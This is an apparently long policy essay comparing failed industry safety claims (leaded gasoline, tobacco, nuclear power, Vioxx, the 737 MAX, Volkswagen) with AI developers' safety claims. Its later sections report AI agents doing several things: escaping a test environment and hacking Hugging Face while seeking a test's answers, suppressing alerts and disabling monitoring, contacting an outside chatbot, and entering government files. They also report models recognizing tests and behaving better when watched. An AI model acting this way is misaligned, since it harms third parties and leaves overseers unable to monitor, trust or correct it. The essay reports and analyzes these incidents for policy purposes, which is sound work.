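Some of the dates are open to argument. The count for leaded gasoline starts in 1965, when Clair Patterson published his paper on lead in ordinary Americans. Starting from Yandell Henderson's rough estimate in 1925 would give 51 years instead of 11. The count stops in 1976 because the court then let the EPA act without proof of harm, although leaded gasoline stayed on sale for another 20 years. The count for cigarettes runs from the large cancer studies of 1950 to Philip Morris's admission in 1999, although officials had stopped believing the industry by 1964.

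The count for American reactors starts with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. It could also reasonably start with the partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966, which would make it about 12 years. The nuclear waste count starts in 1990, when the regulator abandoned its own first date. The Fukushima count starts with the government panel's warning, and would be under three years if it started with TEPCO's calculation. The Vioxx count starts with the VIGOR trial, the OxyContin count with the original label's warning about crushed tablets, and the MAX count with the test pilot's ten-second response in a simulator.

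### How the claims came apart

The companies usually held the best evidence, but the two longest delays, over cigarettes and nuclear waste, are exceptions. Medical journals had published the case against cigarettes, and anyone could see that the United States had no repository for spent reactor fuel. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why a weak claim lasts. Many smokers did not want to quit and officials did not want to close reactors, so both had reasons to keep accepting what they were told.

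Only the Japanese power companies depended mainly on an unqualified assurance of safety. The others made claims that an industry can keep making despite a good deal of bad news: that nobody had proven harm, that their checks and calculations were good enough, or that a solution was coming.

Accidents discredited three of the safety claims, and outside scientists, plaintiffs and judges did much to discredit the others. Regulators seldom found the fault first, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the review that undermined its own risk study. Merck was the only company to find the fault itself, in the trial that led it to withdraw Vioxx.

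Safety claims collapsed faster when the harm was sudden and easy to count. Claims about reactors, drugs and aircraft lasted nine years or less, while claims about lead, cigarettes and waste lasted 11 or more. The contrast is sharper when measured from the start of the harm. The MAX, for example, flew for less than five months after its first crash. But sudden harm also has to stand out, and the heart attacks caused by Vioxx did not.

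Stricter rules might explain the difference instead. Reactors, drugs and aircraft needed a regulator's approval, while leaded gasoline and cigarettes did not. Nuclear waste is some evidence against this explanation, but one case can't settle the matter. The regulator had to defend its forecast, and the process still took 22 years.

### What the companies lost

Most of the companies are still in business. Ethyl's successor, NewMarket, sells fuel additives. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, still sells Marlboro and earned more than $8 billion in both 2023 and 2024. Merck's sales in 2024 were about $64 billion, roughly 25 times the annual sales Vioxx once had. Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, partly because of the pandemic, but it delivered 600 airliners in 2025, its most since 2018. TEPCO is under government control and will be paying for the accident for decades, but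 it is running a reactor again.

Regulators and courts withdrew permission to operate, but usually for one product or for a limited time. The broadest withdrawal was in Japan, where every reactor stopped after the Fukushima accident. Purdue came closest to losing everything, because of lawsuits and because it had no other product large enough to sustain the company.

Governments and customers often needed the company that had failed them. Japan kept TEPCO in business partly so that it could compensate the evacuees. American states receive more settlement money when people buy more cigarettes. An airline that stopped buying from Boeing would have waited years for aircraft from Airbus, the only other large manufacturer. A company can survive after the safety claims it depended on have failed, because closing it would also hurt the people with the power to do so.

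It is also easy to blame an accident for losses that had other causes. American utilities ordered almost no reactors after Three Mile Island, but orders had collapsed before the accident, as Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. By late 1975 utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and canceled nine more, largely because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

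### Why failed claims are the ones people study

People remember these seven claims because they turned out to be false. Few historians write about a product that was as safe as its maker said. So the cases can show how a false claim survives, but not how often companies' safety claims are false.

The cases also can't show which features are warning signs. Suppose 100 companies each make a safety claim, and ten of the claims are false. The company holds the best evidence about all ten false claims, but also about 81 of the 90 true ones. Learning that a company holds the best evidence would then raise the chance that its claim is false only from 10 percent to 11 percent, which makes the feature almost useless as a warning.

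The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies that includes leaded gasoline, has had the same difficulty. In every case in its first volume, from 2001, authorities had ignored a warning. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the second volume and accepted only four as false alarms. One was the US government's attempt in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, and some died as a result. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

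Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced is stronger than their evidence supports. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were later highly confident that the danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 cases were real risks, but scientists had not settled the question in another third. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. The count also leaves out sound safety claims that nobody challenged.

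### Gene splicing and engineered crops

Recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, alarmed some of the scientists who first made it. In the early 1970s a colleague warned the biochemist Paul Berg that tumor-virus genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and Berg postponed his experiment. In July 1974 he and other leading scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop giving bacteria new kinds of resistance genes and to stop joining animal-virus genes to plasmids, pieces of DNA that can carry genes into bacteria (*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

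Researchers observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and journalists present, and most agreed that the work should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, issued those rules the next year. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how the rules matched precautions to danger. Some experiments required airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory.

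The NIH relaxed the rules within a few years as the dangers came to look minimal. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had carried out millions of experiments without incident and that most such work was no longer regulated. They had helped organize the Asilomar meeting and had reason to think well of it. Experiments done under strict containment also can't show that it was unnecessary, but the many later, unregulated ones can.

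*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar a "near-mythic" precedent for scientists who want to govern themselves. It is a weaker precedent for companies, because the scientists who stopped work in 1974 had no product on sale and the NIH could withdraw funding from grantees who ignored its rules.

Genetically engineered crops are a closer comparison, because the companies selling them also supplied much of the safety data. By 2015 farmers grew them on about 12 percent of the world's planted cropland. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found no evidence that the foods then on sale were riskier to health than ordinary ones. The report compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, with trends in Britain and western Europe, where few had. The trends for cancer, obesity, autism and several other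 conditions did not differ in ways that suggested the crops were a cause.

The comparison was rough, and the committee warned that it could have missed subtle or slow effects. Many of the animal studies were small. Expert bodies disagreed about whether glyphosate, the weedkiller sprayed on many of the crops, can cause cancer. Weeds in many places had evolved resistance to it. The crops had not noticeably sped up the growth of American harvests, so some hopes for them were exaggerated, as were some fears.

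In this case the companies had much of the evidence, and their main health claim has held up so far, but Europeans largely rejected the food. Cigarette companies made a false claim and kept their customers for decades. Whether people accept a product is therefore poor evidence of whether its maker told the truth.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would begin with a list that did not depend on the outcomes, such as every airliner that regulators certified in the 1980s. Researchers would record what each maker claimed and what depended on that claim. They would also decide beforehand what counts as a failure and how long to wait for one. The people recording who ignored which warnings should not know which products failed, because ignored warnings are easy to find after a disaster. The sample should also cover more countries, since six of the seven cases here are American.

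Nicholas Downing and colleagues did something close to this for drugs in 2017, following all 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Three were withdrawn over safety, and 71, about a third, either left the market or received a serious new warning. A withdrawal like that of Vioxx is therefore rare, but new safety problems after approval are common. Nobody has a comparable list of safety claims across all industries, and making one would require many judgments about which claims a business depended on.

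### Can history guide AI policy?

People compare AI to many things besides older industries. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* surveys 55 comparisons, including a brain, a weapon and electricity, and argues that the choice of comparison can influence policy. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favored tougher policing more than those who read about it as a "virus". The effect was limited, since most people in both groups favored tougher policing. The review also warns that calling AI a "product" leads people toward product-safety law, which may miss risks that arise during development.

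Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, tries to match the precedent to the technology. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can monitor, he suggests looking to nuclear controls. If it is dangerous but easily accessible, the rules for genetic engineering may fit better, and if its risks are minimal, the rules for the internet may. This is sensible, but people must agree on how dangerous AI is before they can choose a precedent, and many of them turned to history to answer that very question.

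*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes an "analogy trap" in which policymakers treat AI as a tool, even though its effects are neither fully predictable nor fully attributable to any one person. The political scientist Julia Morse, in the abstract of a talk for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Back to the future?* (2025), notes that past institutions grew out of political conditions that may not exist for AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) acknowledges that its case studies compress decades into simple stories. The table above has the same limitation, since each row reduces a long dispute to a few phrases.

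Hatz answers part of this criticism. She found that researchers also use nuclear history to borrow concepts and to make bold proposals seem open to discussion, neither of which requires a close match. But some of the researchers she reviewed also warn that there is only one nuclear history, that it can't be rerun with a different policy, and that the record may be biased. Using seven cases helps, but it doesn't remove the bias if all seven were chosen because they failed.

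A comparison can be useful even if AI companies do not behave like cigarette companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the tobacco and oil industries to argue for early transparency, but says it does not mean to suggest that AI developers share those industries' motives. The Vioxx case supports this approach, because a placebo trial was worth running whether or not Merck's scientists were honest.

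*GPS-Bench* (2026) tries to measure whether precedents help by testing how well a model can identify how governance broke down in a given case. Adding historical examples from outside AI raised accuracy from 75 to 83 percent. This modestly supports learning from older industries, but there is no agreed set of correct answers, so the researchers had to build an approximate one from 26 AI incidents. Regulators also can't use matches between new failures and old ones to estimate how often a developer's safety claims will turn out to be true.

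## Where AI developers differ from all of these industries

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a public statement that named extinction as a risk from AI. No company in the seven cases told the public that its product might wipe out humanity. The AI industry has no agreed measure of that risk. AI models may detect when they are being tested for safety, and developers replace them within months. Most AI developers also have no operating permit that a regulator could suspend.

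### Why would a company warn people about its own product?

One explanation for AI developers' warnings about their own technology is that they are good for business. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that cigarette companies responded to bad news by asking for more research, whereas AI executives direct attention to future catastrophes. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points to March 2023, when Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models and then did not observe it. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time.

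But the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed that call. The final AI Act also included rules for the most capable general-purpose models, while the European Commission's 2021 draft had none. If the companies meant their warnings to weaken the law, they had little success.

A company can benefit from giving an accurate warning about its own industry. General Electric warned accurately that a nuclear accident could be ruinous, and this helped the nuclear industry get its liability cap. Kayser-Bril also writes that the industry always minimized either the risk or the size of an accident, which it usually did, but not in this case.

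AI companies could benefit in similar ways. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (September 2026), an analyst said the largest developers were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller ones. At the time, investors expected Anthropic and OpenAI to sell shares. The large developers wanted to choose their own evaluators, and Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing center, noted that they were not asking for more oversight from that center.

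Dario Amodei addressed part of this complaint in a November 30 essay on AI legislation. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the conservative commentary site Hot Air, he proposed requiring tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and letting the government block a model's training as well as its release. Hot Air objects that the evaluators would come from a small community with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. That objection is a good reason for strict rules on who may be an evaluator, but it is not evidence that Anthropic invented the danger.

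The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or higher. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology and before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions of dollars in shares.

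Alexander makes a strong case that the warnings are sincere. He shows less about how the companies use them, because a company can profit from a warning even if its founder has always believed it. His evidence also supports only the warnings, and many of the independent experts who share Amodei's fear do not share his confidence that a company like Anthropic can manage the danger. Coxon left because he thought it was "gambling with our lives."

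In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz says that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and argues that they would not do this if they were using fear as marketing. But a company using fear as marketing might still want the public to hear the warning only with reassurance that the company has the problem under control, because the warning alone would not help its share price.

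*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) found that 75 public documents from three AI companies paired warnings of broad and urgent risk with a portrayal of the companies as responsible stewards, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went wrong. An analysis of language can't establish the companies' motives for writing this way.

### Does a warning make "we can handle it" more important?

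Suppose the heater firm announced that a faulty heater could blow up a whole street, but that its safety valve would prevent this. A critic who found a bad valve would not have to prove that heaters are dangerous, because the firm had already conceded it. Cigarette companies could always reply that no harm had been proven. That reply is much harder for a developer that has warned of extinction, so its defense depends more on its claim to have the danger under control.

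California is using OpenAI's warnings against it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's Office points out in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models.

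But a warning can also make a company's failure seem less serious. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That phrase suggests the attack was about AI in general, when it also reflected on OpenAI's own test environment. Warning labels similarly helped cigarette companies in court.

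AI developers can also make the weaker claim that they are safer than their rivals. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming no matter who builds it, so careful companies should be among the leaders. On that argument, Anthropic needs only to be safer than its rivals, and proof that its safeguards are poor does little to weaken that argument if theirs are worse. A developer that promises safety outright therefore depends more on the claim "we can handle it" than one that promises only to be safer than the others.

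### No agreed measure of the danger

American regulators use one core meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark for nuclear plants, and drug researchers can count heart attacks per patient. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI catastrophe. Collman and colleagues found in 2025 that the developers' frameworks gave no probabilities and did not state how much risk would be acceptable. They contrast this with NASA, which often publishes both its estimate of the chance of catastrophic failure and the level of risk at which it would stop.

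They want developers to estimate the chance of failing to foresee, detect, or adequately safeguard against a dangerous capability, and then the risk that remains. The frameworks instead deal mostly with dangers companies have already identified. Anthropic's March 2025 framework, for example, made no commitments about highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand them well enough. In practice, leaving a risk out treats it as zero, so a company that understands a risk poorly should give a wide range for it.

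Collman and colleagues published their critique through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think building superintelligent AI with today's knowledge would probably end in disaster. They suspect that honest calculations would show the developers' risks to be unacceptable, but they can't know this until somebody does the calculations.

Estimates of the risk from AI are mostly personal judgments. Among the experts Alexander cites, Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, puts it at about 80 percent. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, says he isn't worried. Experts disagreed even more about the risk of reactor accidents in 1957, but engineers could later base their estimates on the failure rates of parts.

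A good record would not soon show that the risk of catastrophe is low. If developers had released 30 frontier models without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent with a risk of nearly 10 percent per model, since at that risk there would be about a 5 percent chance of all 30 being released without one. It would be even weaker evidence about a new model that was far more capable than the others.

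Current assessments of AI risk state their conclusions in words rather than numbers. For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. "Plausibly" may be the most honest word available, but a company's directors can't compare it with a numerical limit on risk.

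METR also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This measures ability, not harm. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a new model late or not at all.

Incidents would be easier to count. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how much testing OpenAI did, and not all of the incidents were successful attacks.

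If every developer reported losses of control per million hours of agent work, using the same definition, outsiders could at least see whether safeguards were improving. Airlines track near misses for a similar reason. Andrew Strait, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the Associated Press that AI has no universal standards for safety testing. Developers would therefore first have to agree on what to count.

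### A product that may recognize the test

A relief valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching. But developers and outside evaluators have found that recent AI models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and sometimes behave better when they do.

By 2015 Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

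Researchers at West Virginia University attached portable instruments to cars and measured their emissions on the road. They reported in 2014 that two Volkswagen models were far over the limit. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. The regulators did not have to prove fraud first, because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell the cars.

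Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognized emissions tests, so investigators could look for the code, the e-mails and the people responsible. An AI model can learn to recognize tests without anyone at the developer intending it. The model learns from text, some of it about how people test AI, and then from training that rewards good behavior in artificial situations. A developer can therefore run its tests honestly, report every result and still mislead the public, because it is itself mistaken about how the model behaves outside tests. Laws against fraud would do little to prevent this.

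Measuring AI models in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, would help only partly. A car rigged to cheat on emissions tests pollutes too much on every trip, so a modest amount of driving exposed it. But the AI behavior people fear most may be very rare. If a model did something dangerous in one of every million real tasks, a check of 1,000 tasks would miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

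A developer could monitor every task instead, but a capable model might interfere with the monitoring. OpenAI reported in early October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

AI researchers have one advantage over the people who tested Volkswagens. They can search a model's internal calculations for signs that it has recognized a test, suppress those signs, and see whether its behavior gets worse. The method is promising, but researchers can't yet be sure of finding every sign.

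### Will accidents teach us in time?

An AI developer could release several new models in the 20 months that the FAA spent reviewing the 737 MAX. Some AI accidents might also be impossible to undo. Nobody can retrieve every copy of a stolen model, and a system that had escaped control might prevent people from correcting the mistake.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI requires such different treatment. In "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. They compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work.

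Their argument depends on separating progress in AI methods from the use of those methods. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but a hospital or bank has to build it into a product, test it and change how people work. This is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

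Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment. If so, regulators would have time to act, as they did after the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading may have contributed to a sudden fall in share prices. Regulators responded with new rules to halt trading in such cases. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient and to reduce uncertainty about AI. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do more harm than good.

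The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this view. OpenAI's agents carried it out while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and use flaws in software. The main model was an internal research model with reduced safeguards, so the harm came from development, before any deployment to customers. Hugging Face had not adopted the model. An organization can limit the risks from its own use of AI and still be harmed by someone else's agent.

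In other respects the attack was the kind of accident that Narayanan and Kapoor would expect people to learn from. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between July 9 and 13. It identified two flaws in its own software and reported that the agents had opened only five of its customers' datasets. Its investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's answers, while METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it scored them. Developers could use either explanation to decide what to fix.

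The disagreement is about whether serious failures will first appear in small, survivable forms. The incidents of 2026 suggest that some will, but they can't show that the worst will. People also have to notice the small failures. In June an OpenAI agent got into private files on Australian government websites while collecting health data. OpenAI did not detect this until August and notified the government in September, through a low-level public e-mail address, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

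### What Cruise could lose and OpenAI could not

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, needed permits from California to run cars without drivers. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. It hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. State officials said Cruise had not initially shown them the dragging, but Cruise said it had played them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that a bad internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

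On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. General Motors cited cost and competition, so the accident was not the only reason, but Cruise had never recovered its position.

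California took 22 days to suspend the permits Cruise needed to run its driverless cars. OpenAI needed no state permit to train or test its models, and in July 2026 the European Commission could not yet use its new power to withdraw a model. China is a partial exception, because it requires companies to register many chatbots with the government before the public can use them.

OpenAI therefore decided for itself what to stop. In August it said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It held back its largest planned training run until August 28.

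On September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. It also shelved a new model planned for release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Anthropic has since delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

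These pauses were sacrifices in a competitive industry, and more than most companies in the older cases did voluntarily. But each developer chose when its pause began, what it covered and when it would end. Cruise, by contrast, could not put driverless cars back on California's streets until the state allowed it.

Officials began by asking OpenAI for information. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties sent it questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026), and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served it with a subpoena.

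California sued OpenAI on November 16, about four months after the attack, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and, according to the Associated Press, wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices in question. It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all its incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet tested the allegations.

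The civil penalties could be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money.

California also has a financial interest in the industry's success. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued, but a judge considering a broad order against OpenAI will know how much depends on the company, as officials in Japan did when deciding what to do with TEPCO.

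California once had something closer to a permit it could withhold. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set Attorney General Rob Bonta's conditions for not opposing the reorganization OpenAI wanted in October 2025. One condition was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. Bonta had the most leverage before the reorganization. Afterward, like the FDA once it had approved Vioxx, he had to build a case.

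Australia found that it had even less power over OpenAI. The agent that entered its health websites broke no current Australian law, HeadTopics reports, and OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans to create an AI regulator, require companies to report breaches and introduce a bill next year, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary.

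American developers don't need permits, but the government can still stop them. Leicht's *The Flood* (July 2026) called US policy "a licensing regime by executive fiat," at times draconian and at times almost absent. In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models, stopping them faster than most permit systems would have. But under the US approach, developers can't find out what evidence of safety they need, and the public can't tell whether a decision was made for safety reasons.

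Leicht also notes that developers can avoid the government's attention by using their best models only inside the company. A permit that covered only sales would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the main model involved. California required permits for testing driverless cars as well as for running a taxi service, since a car can hurt someone during testing. A permit for AI would likewise have to apply before a powerful model had any route to the internet, including any the developer believed it had closed.
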